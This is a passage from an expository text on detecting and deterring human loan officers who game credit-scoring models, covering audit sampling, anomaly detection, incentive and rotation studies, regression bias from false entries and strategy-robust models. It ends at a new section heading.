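If 5% of files are false, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one false file. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 39%, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 files to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the sample is small compared with the total number of files.

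It also assumes that the auditor recognises a false file on sight, which is hard if the officer left out a document. If the auditor detects only 30% of false files, the effective q is 1.5% instead of 5%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 92% to 53%. Asking a credit bureau about applicants' debts might therefore help more than doubling the sample would.

Targeted audits find more false files for the same effort. After the month of gaming, a random sample of 50 of the invented lender's 6,200 loans would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the 200 false files. Eight of the 18 fifth-band files from one of the flagged officers would be false, so an auditor who checked five of those 18 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

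Random audits remain necessary because targeted ones cannot show how common manipulation is. An auditor who checks only officers with unusual logs will miss false entries that leave the logs looking normal. A random sample gives an estimate for the whole lender, though a rough one if the sample is small. If all 50 files in a sample are clean, as many as 6% of the lender's files could still contain false entries. Random selection also gives every officer some reason to expect a check.

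A lender might spend half its audit budget on a random sample and half on flagged cases. It should report the two sets of results separately, since a combined detection rate would rise whenever the team got better at choosing which cases to flag. The random sample should also include refused applications. The European bank archived documents only for loans that went ahead, so its checkers could not have used the files to check whether an officer had unfairly lowered a refused applicant's score.

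### Automated searches for unusual records

Software can search for combinations of data that honest reporting would rarely produce. In a simple example of this *anomaly detection*, Camacho and Conover searched for duplicated families in Colombia. They ranked each municipality and month by the share of families whose scores on all four parts of the poverty formula matched another family's, and flagged the records above the 80th percentile. The number of people flagged depended on this cutoff, and they could not count the mistakes because they had no set of verified records.

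The flagged scores allow a rough estimate of how many flags were mistakes. About 3% of the people flagged scored above the cut-off of 47. Nobody had a reason to falsify a score that high, so those records were probably honest. If honest families were equally likely to score above or below 47, another 3% of the flagged people would be honest ones below it, and about 6% of the flags would be mistakes. But the census concentrated on poor neighbourhoods, so honest families were probably more likely to score below 47. If 80% of them did, about 15% of the flags would be mistakes.

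A detector that rarely flags honest files can still produce mostly wrong flags if honest files greatly outnumber false ones. Suppose the invented lender buys a detector that flags 60% of false files and 5% of honest ones. In the month of gaming, it would flag 120 of the 200 false files and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

The lender could discover this by auditing a sample of the flagged files. It would also have to audit a sample of the unflagged files to estimate how many false ones the detector had missed. In this example the 9,390 unflagged files include 80 false ones, so a random sample of 300 would contain only two or three. If a supplier reports only that auditors confirmed most of its flags, the lender still doesn't know how many false files were missed.

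### Independent auditors in Gujarat

The reliability of an audit depends on the people who carry it out. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A typical audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

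*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these *backchecks* but not which readings they would cover. If each reading had a separate 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

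In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit. The regulator could have noticed this bunching without visiting a plant. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. The plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

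Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not seem to be due to better auditors choosing the better-paid work. Ordinary changes in pollution between an audit and a backcheck would not make the auditors' readings consistently lower than the colleges'.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from auditor independence alone. Random assignment, higher pay and backchecks probably reinforced one another. An independent auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who depends on the plant for future work has reason to be lenient even with occasional backchecks. Some non-experimental evidence also suggests that the accuracy bonus in the second year brought a further improvement.

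A lender can repeat many of its officers' measurements, for instance by asking an employer to confirm a salary. An officer's judgement that a job is secure would be harder to check, because a second person may honestly disagree.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency that also suggests independence matters. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements helped predict later downgrades. They cite another study, of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

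## Telling manipulation from a change in the world

An audit can show that particular files are false, but not how much of a rise in defaults those files explain. The economy may have worsened in the same year, or the lender may have started to attract different customers. The central team has to separate these causes before it decides what to repair.

### Four causes of one alarm

The invented lender expects 5% of the borrowers in its fifth score band, just above the cut-off, to default. Suppose the rate rises to 5.8%. A recession could cause this by making every borrower a little riskier. A new group of customers could also cause it. If 200 seasonal workers, who default at 10%, join the band's usual 1,000 borrowers each month, the band will have 50 + 20 = 70 defaults among 1,200 loans, or 5.8%.

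A broken data feed could have the same effect. The link to the credit bureau might fail, so that the lender's system records no debts for 200 applicants a month who belong in the fourth band. Or 25 loan officers might each understate the debts of eight such applicants a month. In either case, if these borrowers default at 10%, the lender again sees 70 defaults among 1,200 loans.

The lender needs a different repair for each cause. In a recession, it should raise its estimates of risk. For the seasonal workers, it needs a model that accounts for irregular income. It has to fix the broken link and rescore the affected applicants. If officers are falsifying debts, it has to stop them and keep the false entries out of the next model's training data.

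The wrong repair can be expensive. If the lender mistakes gaming for a recession and raises the cut-off by one band, it will turn away 1,000 honest fifth-band applicants a month, about 950 of whom would have repaid, and the officers can start lifting applicants into the sixth band. If it mistakes a recession for gaming, it will investigate its officers while continuing to lend on risk estimates that are too low. If it refits the model while the link is broken, the model will treat people without debts as fairly risky, and it will be wrong again once someone fixes the link.

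### A bank that paid half its officers by volume

A lender can separate its officers' behaviour from the state of the economy more easily if only some officers have the incentive to misbehave. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, working paper, 2014, revised 2017) studies a pilot scheme at one of the largest US commercial banks. The bank's small-business loan officers in New England had always earned a fixed salary. From January 2005, about half of them received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus based on the value and number of their loans and the speed of their decisions. The bank hoped they would look for new customers.

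An earlier merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and the bank assigned the officers on one of them to the pilot. The assignment was not random, but the two groups' applications and decisions had not differed significantly in 2004. The data cover more than 30,000 applications over two years.

Officers on the bonus made about 31% more loans, and their average loan grew by 15%. Neither the number nor the quality of applications changed significantly, so the officers were not finding new customers. They approved 59% of applications, up from 44%, while salaried officers approved 51%, up from 45%. About 17% of their loans were larger than the customer had asked for, compared with 3% of the salaried officers' loans.

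In the bonus group, the share of loans that defaulted within a year rose from 4.2% for those made in 2004 to 5.2% for those made in 2005. In the salaried group, it rose from 4.2% to 4.3%. A recession should have raised both rates, so the difference of 0.9 percentage points between the two increases is the estimated effect of the bonus.

In the journal version of their paper, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) report a 24% increase in defaults, which matches a comparison of 5.2% with the 4.2% average for all loans made on salary. Their regression, which controls for officer, industry and month, gives an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the salaried group's 4.3%. The first version, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), gave 28% as its main figure.

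The increase in defaults is less certain than the increase in lending. Based on the raw counts, the 0.9-point difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The regression's standard error is only 0.3 points, and the case for a real effect depends heavily on it.

### Ignoring bad signs

Agarwal and Ben-David also estimated a default model from the 2004 loans, as a stand-in for the bank's own, and used it to predict defaults on the 2005 loans. The salaried officers' loans defaulted more often when the model predicted higher risk. For the bonus group's loans, this relationship was about one-seventh as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

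They conclude that officers on the bonus overlooked unfavourable soft information. The applicants these officers approved had credit scores similar to those of the salaried officers' borrowers, so the paperwork had not become worse. But officers also interviewed each applicant. A salaried officer might turn away a shop owner with good accounts who could not explain how she would replace her largest customer, while an officer on the bonus had more reason to approve her.

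On this account, the officers did not falsify anything. An auditor who compared the shop owner's file with her tax return and credit report would find they matched. The data were as accurate as before, but borrowers with the same data were now riskier as a group, because the officers had stopped turning away the doubtful ones.

The model also failed because the 2004 data contained few unusually large loans, which gave it little basis for predicting how such loans would turn out. The failure was concentrated in loans that were unusually large or exceeded the customer's request. For other loans, the model's predictive power did not differ significantly between the two groups. This part of the failure is closer to input drift than to lost soft information, although the bonus caused both.

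Nobody can directly observe what the officers learned and ignored. Their own risk ratings of applicants appeared to count for two-thirds less in approval decisions under the bonus, which is some evidence that they ignored what they learned, but the change is not statistically significant. The first version of the paper instead reported that the officers' ratings had become more favourable and counted for twice as much, and it called this manipulation of soft information. Talking up a weak applicant and keeping quiet about her weaknesses may lead to the same defaults, so the bank would need to know what each officer thought after the interview to tell them apart.

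The bank's risk managers monitored the pilot every month. Early in 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected and advised ending the pilot, and the bank put all its officers back on fixed salaries. Agarwal and Ben-David had no data on applications from 2006, so they could not test whether the default rate fell after the bonus ended. A fall would have been good evidence that the bonus had raised defaults.

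### Mortgage models that predicted too few defaults

Rajan and colleagues also blame lost soft information for the failure of US subprime mortgage models during the spread of *securitisation*, the pooling and sale of loans to investors. The evidence is less direct because no group of lenders kept the old arrangement as a comparison.

Interest rates are one sign that lenders were using less soft information. In 1997, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, as one would expect if lenders were using little else. In the journal version, Rajan and colleagues add that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

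The study also compares borrowers who fully documented their income and assets with borrowers who did not. Soft information should matter more for the second group, and the model's errors were larger for that group from 2003 onward. Both groups lived largely in the same postal areas, so local house prices should have affected them similarly. But people who cannot document their income may also be the first to suffer in a downturn, so the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

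A model can fail simply because time has passed. To check for this, Rajan and colleagues tested a model on poorly documented loans made before securitisation had become common in that market. They fitted it to loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999, with an average error close to zero.

They also considered whether borrowers had manipulated their credit scores. A score that someone has inflated for an application should drop soon afterwards. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model for predicting default had failed most badly for those with low scores. Manipulation is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, although the paper does not include the detailed results.

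The economy still accounts for much of the failure. For loans made in 2006, the model fitted to 1997–2000 data predicted a default rate 25.5 percentage points too low. Fitting it to all loans up to 2005 reduced the error to 15.1 points, and including the later change in house prices reduced it to 6.1. The loans made in 2004 are better evidence for the incentive effect, because house prices did not fall during the following two years. For those loans, the model predicted a default rate 7.8 points below the actual rate of 13.9%.

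*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) challenges the explanation more directly, by testing default models on millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models also failed on loans made after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's details at the time of the loan relate to later events that trigger default. Lenders may still have become careless before 2008, and the comparison by documentation supports that. But default models also break down without a change in lenders' incentives, so a breakdown alone is weak evidence of one.

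### What false entries do to a coefficient

A simple regression shows how false entries weaken the link between an input and the outcome. Let x be an applicant's spare income, the amount she has left each month after paying her debts, in hundreds of euros. Suppose her chance of repaying is a + bx. An officer who understates her debts overstates her spare income by m, so the lender records r = x + m.

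When the lender fits a line to repayment y and recorded spare income r, the slope is the covariance of r and y, which measures how far they move together, divided by the variance of r. The false amount m has no effect of its own on repayment, so r is related to y only through the true spare income x. The slope is therefore

b · Cov(r, x) / Var(r)

If the officers' false amounts are unrelated to true spare income, this becomes

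b · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(m))

The fraction is below one whenever m varies, so the slope is too small.

Suppose true spare income averages €1,200 with a standard deviation of €400, and the chance of repaying is 92% plus 0.25 percentage points for each €100 of true spare income. On average, 95% of borrowers then repay. Now suppose officers overstate spare income by €400 for half of the applicants, chosen at random. In units of €100, true spare income x has a variance of 16 and the overstatement m has a variance of 4, so the slope of repayment on reported income falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 16/(16 + 4) = 0.2.

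Manipulation does not always lower the slope. If officers add €400 for every applicant, m does not vary, so the slope stays at 0.25 and the *intercept*, the predicted repayment rate at zero spare income, falls from 92% to 91%. If they add more for applicants with less spare income, the recorded figures move closer together and the slope can rise. For example, if an officer raises every figure by a fifth of its distance from €2,000, the slope rises to 0.31 and the intercept falls to about 90.8%.

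Gamba and Hennesy consider borrowers who respond to a model fitted to clean data by altering their own data. They prove that refitting the model leaves its coefficients unchanged if b is zero, and lowers the intercept, the slope or both if b is positive. This holds for the linear model and for the logit and probit models that lenders commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes.

The proof assumes that once the true input is known, the amount of manipulation gives no further information about repayment. This might not hold for operators. If an officer understates debts only for applicants he trusts, the false figures contain some of his own judgement and could predict repayment better than the true ones.

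The lender cannot identify the cause of a change from the coefficients alone. A recession that cut everyone's chance of repaying by one percentage point would lower the intercept from 92% to 91% and leave the slope at 0.25, just as it would if officers falsely added €400 to everyone's spare income. The lender would have to look at other data, such as recorded spare income, which would rise by €400 with the false entries but probably not in a recession.

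Comparing the coefficients of different inputs can also be misleading. Gamba and Hennesy add a second input that nobody can alter, and its coefficient can change too. If the bureau's record of late payments is related to true spare income, it will partly stand in for the figure that officers have distorted. A change in its coefficient therefore does not rule out manipulation of the other input.

### When retraining hides the cause

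Refitting the model to the false entries corrects its average prediction. In the example where officers overstate spare income for half of the applicants, the old model predicts that 4.5% of borrowers will default, but 5% do. The refitted model predicts 5%, so the alarm stops.

The individual predictions are still wrong. Suppose two borrowers both have a recorded spare income of €1,400. The first really has €1,400 and a 4.5% risk of default, while the second has €1,000 and a 5.5% risk. The refitted model predicts a 5% risk for both, so the first borrower may pay a higher interest rate because the second's income was recorded falsely.

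Raising everyone's figure by the same amount does less harm, because Gamba and Hennesy show that lowering the intercept then restores all of the model's original accuracy. Predictions become less accurate when some records are inflated more than others, as they will be if officers change only the applications that fail.

At the invented lender, refitting the model would raise the predicted default rate in the fifth band from 5% to 5.8%. The central team would find that predictions matched outcomes and might conclude that a mild recession had caused the increase. If another 25 officers then moved eight applicants each, the rate would rise to about 6.4%, and the team could refit again. If all the officers stopped, the rate would fall back to 5% and the model would appear to have drifted in the other direction.

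More data does not necessarily help. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regressions more stable but had little effect on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make matters worse if it mixes periods when lenders had different incentives. The team can at least keep the old model running alongside the new one, so the original gap between predictions and outcomes stays visible.

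### Comparisons that separate the causes

The team can learn more by comparing groups that one cause would affect and another would not. The table shows what each cause would typically produce. "Fetched" data come from an outside source, such as a credit bureau, without the officer handling them.

| Cause | Officers with and without the incentive | Typed and fetched data | Near and far from the cut-off | After the cut-off moves |
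|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Defaults rise for both | Agree | Defaults rise in most bands | Excess defaults stay in the same bands |
| New customer group | Depends on who serves them | Agree | Defaults rise wherever the group scores | Excess stays with the group |
| Broken data feed | Defaults rise for both | Disagree for both groups of officers | Defaults rise wherever the field matters | Excess stays with the affected records |
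| Ignored soft information | Defaults rise mainly with the incentive | Agree | Defaults rise where officers have discretion | Excess may move |
| False entries | Defaults rise mainly with the incentive | Typed figures look better | Defaults rise just above the cut-off | Excess moves with the cut-off |

The best way to distinguish false entries from ignored soft information is to compare typed data with fetched data. In the month of gaming, about 44 of every 100 fifth-band files from the 25 officers have understated debts. Some honest files will also differ from the bureau's records, which may be out of date. The team should therefore check whether the typed figure is usually the more favourable one, and whether this happens more often with some officers.

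Default rates in the bands further from the cut-off help to rule out a recession. The lender expects 1,560 defaults a year in bands six to ten. A recession that raised every band's default rate by a sixth, as in the fifth band, would add 260, while chance typically moves the total by about 40. If these bands still had about 1,560 defaults, a recession would be an unlikely explanation for the fifth band's increase. But a recession may hurt the riskiest borrowers first, and they are also the ones nearest the cut-off.

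A change in the cut-off gives a further test, because officers then have reason to change their behaviour at the new one. At the European bank, the jump in defaults after repeated trials moved with the cut-off. But lenders often tighten the cut-off because the economy is getting worse, as that bank did, so the team should compare the change at the new cut-off with the change in bands that passed both before and after.

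### A year at the invented lender

Suppose the gaming seen in that month continues for a year. The team has identified the 25 officers by their unusual numbers of passes near the cut-off, without looking at defaults. It now compares these officers' fifth-band loans with those of the other 75.

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 flagged officers | 5,400 | 390 | 7.2% |
| Other 75 officers | 9,000 | 450 | 5.0% |
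| All officers | 14,400 | 840 | 5.8% |

The gap is 2.2 percentage points. If both groups really had the same default rate, the standard error of the gap would be

√[0.058 × 0.942 × (1/5,400 + 1/9,000)] ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The observed gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. A general downturn should have raised both groups' default rates, but the other 75 officers' rate is still 5.0%, as the model predicted. If a downturn had produced the same 840 defaults, each group would have had a rate of about 5.8%, with 315 defaults among the flagged officers' loans and 525 among the others'.

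A local downturn could explain the gap if the flagged officers work in towns where a large employer has closed. To check, the team can compare officers within the same branch, or see whether the flagged officers' safer borrowers are also defaulting more often. The calculation also assumes that defaults are independent. If officers' true default rates normally differ by about two percentage points because of where they work, the gap is only about 3.6 standard errors. That is still strong evidence of a difference, but not of its cause.

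A new group of customers, such as seasonal workers, could be concentrated among the same 25 officers. If each officer gained eight of them a month, the fifth band would look the same as it does under gaming. But each officer would still have about ten applications in the fourth band, whereas gaming leaves each with two.

The team must not use defaults to choose the 25 officers whose defaults it then tests. An honest officer with 120 fifth-band loans a year can expect six defaults, give or take two or three. If all 100 officers were honest and the team picked the 25 with the most defaults, their default rate would be about 7.5% by luck alone, which is higher than the rate in the table.

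The other 75 officers may not be entirely honest either, in which case the gap understates the problem. Gaming and a recession can also happen in the same year. If a downturn raised every borrower's risk by a fifth, the rates would be 8.7% and 6.0%, and the lender would need to both update its risk estimates and investigate the 25 officers.

Even with all of these checks, the default rates would look the same if the 25 officers had recorded every debt correctly but ignored what they heard in interviews. Checking the debts against the bureau's records could show that the entries were false. If the entries were true, the team would still have to find out why these officers' borrowers defaulted more often, and the reason might be in conversations that nobody recorded.

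## Changing incentives, access and the model

An organisation that finds operators gaming its model can change what they gain from a favourable score, who handles each case, which entries operators can alter, or the model itself. In the operator's inequality, g · a > e + d · f, pay and career prospects mainly affect the gain, g. Access controls and a different model mostly reduce a, the increase in the chance of a pass from entering a false figure.

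### Paying for loans that borrowers repay

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested three ways of paying loan officers. The researchers recruited just over 200 officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge real small-business loan applications that a large lender had already processed. They knew how the loans had turned out, so they could pay officers for results without waiting. In each session an officer judged six files, without knowing that four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had refused.

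The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. The table gives the payments in rupees. A typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time. The last two columns follow from the rates if the refused application counts as a bad loan.

| Scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Decline | Approve all six | Judge all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
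| Weak incentive | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong incentive | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under the volume bonus, an officer loses money by turning down a bad loan. Under the weak incentive, an officer with perfect judgement earns only 20 rupees more than one who approves everything, compared with 200 rupees more under the strong incentive.

With the weak incentive, officers approved 71% of applications. The volume bonus raised approvals by about eight percentage points and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan. The strong incentive lowered approvals by at most 3.6 points, but it made officers 11 points less likely to approve a loan that had gone bad. Officers were therefore choosing borrowers better, not just approving fewer of them. Profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, or about 3% of the median loan.

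Officers on the volume bonus still refused about a fifth of the applications, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers cared about their reputations.

The officers also rated each applicant's risk. These ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told the officers that the staff running the sessions would never review the ratings. Even so, officers on the volume bonus gave more favourable ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the study's results section (0.3 in its introduction). They may have looked less carefully for bad signs, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were safe. A central team that relied on such ratings could mistake a riskier set of loans for a safer one.

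### A penalty that comes too late

A lender cannot reward repayment on the day it makes a loan. More than 90% of the defaults in the Indian lender's files came within five months, so a bonus based on defaults would have to wait about that long. Cole and colleagues tested a three-month delay in sessions where officers paid three rupees for each extra section of a file they read. Compared with the weak incentive paid immediately, the strong incentive led officers to buy about 1.2 more sections when it was also paid immediately, but about 0.5 fewer when it was delayed. But loans approved under a delayed volume bonus were more profitable than those approved under an immediate one.

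In another version, officers received 200 rupees at the start and could lose it through bad decisions, similar to a bank clawing back a bonus. This had no statistically significant effect on how much of the files they read and only a modest effect on profit.

A penalty for defaults could also discourage false entries. Suppose the invented lender, which pays officers €60 per loan, deducts D euros when a loan defaults. For an applicant with a 10% risk of default, a false debt figure that raises the chance of a pass by 60 percentage points is then worth

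0.6 × (60 − 0.1D)

The officer's effort and expected punishment come to €22, so he no longer gains from the false entry once the deduction, D, exceeds about €233. If he values a deduction a year away at only half its amount, the lender has to deduct about €467 to deter him.

This would also cost honest officers money. With D at €233, an officer can expect to lose €12 on an ordinary loan in the fifth band but only €3 on one in the safest band. That gives him a reason to discourage applicants who narrowly pass, even though the lender wants their business. The lender could raise the officer's fee for such loans, but that would restore some of the reward for getting applicants over the cut-off.

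The Indian experiment supports paying loan officers for loan quality, but it did not test whether such pay reduces false entries. The officers never met the applicants and could not alter the files, so the results concern only effort and judgement. The sessions also could not show whether officers would have found ways around the scheme after a year in the job.

### A successor who will see the file

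Paying operators for good outcomes gives them a reason to hide bad ones if they report the outcomes themselves. Career concerns created a similar problem among loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated the firm's risk every month, so a poor rating could suggest that the officer had lent unwisely. The bank recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses this policy to study how officers behave when they expect a colleague to take over.

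Officers could rate a firm that was not in default 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the safest. After a year with the same officer, firms rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default in the next 12 months than firms rated 1, controlling for other banks' ratings. After two years the difference had disappeared, because officers had given good ratings to firms that were in trouble. By the end of the third year, the difference was 28 points.

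Officers' learning about their firms over time does not explain the pattern, because the ratings became worse in the second year. Changes in the firms do not explain it either, since other banks' ratings of them stayed steady. About 58% of the relationships that reached month 34 ended within three months. Officers who kept their firms had improved their ratings as much as those who lost them, so expecting a successor was enough to improve the ratings.

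An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. If exposure does twice the damage, an officer who thinks only of her career does better to admit a problem when she thinks the chance of discovery is above a half. If it does four times the damage, the threshold falls to a quarter. New officers lost nothing by reporting a problem in their first six months.

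These figures come from a draft, and the abstract of the published article, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), reports the same effect on accuracy. The study cannot show whether three years is the best interval, because it covers only one rule. Ratings became less informative again after the third year, and more frequent rotation might have prevented that. But each new officer starts without some of the previous officer's knowledge of the firm.

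*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) finds, using data on individual loans, that rotation can also hurt performance. If the information about a borrower is soft, the bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to work hard. Rotation is therefore a better remedy when a successor can check the file against documents than when everything depends on an impression of the borrower.

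Consumer loan officers have no three-year relationship with a borrower to hand over, so a lender could instead have a second officer, chosen at random, handle any resubmission of a failed application. The first officer could no longer adjust the reported debts until the application passed, and a colleague would see the figure he had entered. The applicant would have to explain her circumstances twice, and the second officer would not have heard the first conversation. The arrangement would fail if both officers earned a fee for every application that passed and learned to help each other.

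### Which entries an officer can change

The Argentine bank had a second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. Officers had no discretion over it, and its ability to predict default did not change as rotation approached. At the European bank, almost all of the improvement in ratings between trials came from figures that officers typed in. Both findings support limiting what operators can enter, although neither bank tested the controls below in an experiment.

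The most direct control is to fetch the data from an independent source. If the invented lender gets debts from a credit bureau and salaries from employers, an officer cannot understate the debts or inflate the salaries. But the bureau's records may not yet show that an applicant paid off a loan last week, or that her former husband pays half of another. Someone has to be able to correct such records, and the lender would need to watch that person instead. Many borrowers also have no record to fetch. Only 66% of the Indian loan files included a credit bureau report. And when a data feed fails, as it did in Allegheny County, operators without permission to edit the data cannot fix the errors.

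A lender can also lock the fields after the first score, so that only a second person can change them. At the European bank, the manipulation seems to have begun after the first rejection, and a lock would have stopped manipulation of that kind. It would also have stopped officers from correcting typing errors on their own. If one in ten of the invented lender's 4,000 failed applications contains a real mistake, a reviewer who needs 15 minutes for each would spend 100 hours a month on them. Some officers would probably learn to enter the false figure the first time, leaving no earlier entry to compare it with.

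A lighter control lets the officer make the change but requires a reason. An honest officer can easily give one if he has a document to attach, but it is harder to justify a correction that depends on something the applicant said, such as that she misunderstood a question about overtime. Reasons given without evidence may also be of little use, as with the bypass codes in organ allocation. A lender should ask for the document and check a sample, because officers given a list of standard reasons would mostly learn which one to pick.

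Finally, the system can hide how far an application is from the cut-off. Suppose the same false debt figure would lift 60% of the applicants in band four over the cut-off, 20% in band three, 10% in band two and 5% in band one. An officer who knows that an applicant is in band four expects to gain €36 from the false figure, more than its cost of €22. If he knows only that she failed, the average chance of success is about 24% and the expected gain is €14, so he would not enter it. In practice, he could partly guess the distance from her circumstances. If he can resubmit freely, he will also soon find out where the cut-off is, so hiding the distance works best together with a lock.

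It also makes an honest officer less useful. He cannot tell which refusals were so close that a small error would have changed the result, so he does not know which ones deserve a second look. He also cannot tell an applicant that she would qualify if she paid off €1,000.

### Letting the model expect manipulation

Instead of preventing manipulation, a modeller can assume that it will happen and choose a rule that still works. Computer scientists call this *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. They treat it as a game. The designer first publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their data. In a simple version, a person with true data x presents data x′ chosen to maximise

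v · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if x′ passes and 0 if it fails, v is the value of a pass, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The designer wants the rule whose decisions are most often right after everyone has responded.

Suppose the designer wants to accept people with a true score of 60 or more. A pass is worth €50 to an applicant, and each extra point costs €10 to obtain. If the cut-off is 60, everyone with a true score of at least 55 will reach it. If the designer raises the cut-off to 65, only people with a true score of at least 60 will find it worthwhile to reach it. The decisions are right again, but an applicant with a true score of 62 now has to spend €30 to get the pass she already deserved, and she fails if she is too honest to do so.

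Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a method that an organisation can apply to its own data. Their model gives each person a graded benefit, such as a credit limit, instead of a pass or fail. With one input, the benefit is β₀ + βx′, and the cost of changing x to x′ is

(α / 2γ) · (x′ − x)²

A high α means that the input is hard to change, and a high γ means that the person is good at gaming. The person gains β for each unit of x′ and stops when the next unit would cost as much as it brings, which happens at

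x′ = x + γβ / α

The more weight the rule puts on an input, the more people will change it. An ordinary regression ignores this and picks the β₀ and β that best fit the original data. The *strategy-robust* rule minimises the average of

[y − β₀ − β(x + γβ / α)]²

where y is the benefit that the organisation would ideally give. With several inputs, α becomes a table of costs, because changing one input can make another easier to change.

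Suppose the ideal benefit is x plus noise, where x has mean zero and variance one, and α is 1. Half of the people cannot game the rule (γ = 0), and half can (γ = 2). An ordinary regression sets β to 1. The gamers then raise their input by two units, which adds 2 to the average squared error. The strategy-robust rule sets β to about 0.59 and lowers β₀ to allow for average gaming, which reduces the added error to 0.29.

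An organisation that refitted its regression after each round of gaming would move β from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settle at about 0.68. The added error there is 0.32, not much worse than under the best rule, but the organisation would have made poor decisions along the way. The lasting damage arises because some people are better at gaming than others. If everyone were equally good at it, all inputs would rise by the same amount and a lower β₀ would correct the rule completely.

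### What the robust rule costs

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three inputs, in which the most informative was also the easiest to change. They chose this case to show how badly ordinary methods can fail.

| Rule | Average squared error without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Refitted three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
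| Refitted 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Strategy-robust, with wrong cost estimates | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The robust rule was by far the best first attempt when people manipulated their data. When nobody did, its error was more than 30 times that of the ordinary regression, because it gave up much of the most useful information. An organisation should therefore have evidence of manipulation before it adopts such a rule. It also needs a reasonable estimate of how hard it is for people to manipulate their data, although in the simulation even rules based on wrong estimates did much better than one that ignored manipulation.

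Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to measure how hard it is for people to change the behavior a model scores. An app recorded how participants used their phones, as digital lenders there do when they calculate credit scores. In some weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit, such as making more calls. People changed their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. They found it harder to change a complicated measure, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than a simple average.

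The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. They told only some participants how the rule worked. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, and of the robust models by about 8%. The experiment is good evidence that a modeller can measure how hard it is for people to manipulate their behaviour and use this to make a model more robust. But it covered only phone habits and small rewards, and a person who stands to gain a large loan may try much harder.

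The online appendix to the latest version of this work, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), has separate estimation methods for "greenfield" and "brownfield" cases, which presumably means new systems and those already in use. The distinction matters to most lenders because their past data may contain years of manipulation.

### When the operator does the manipulating

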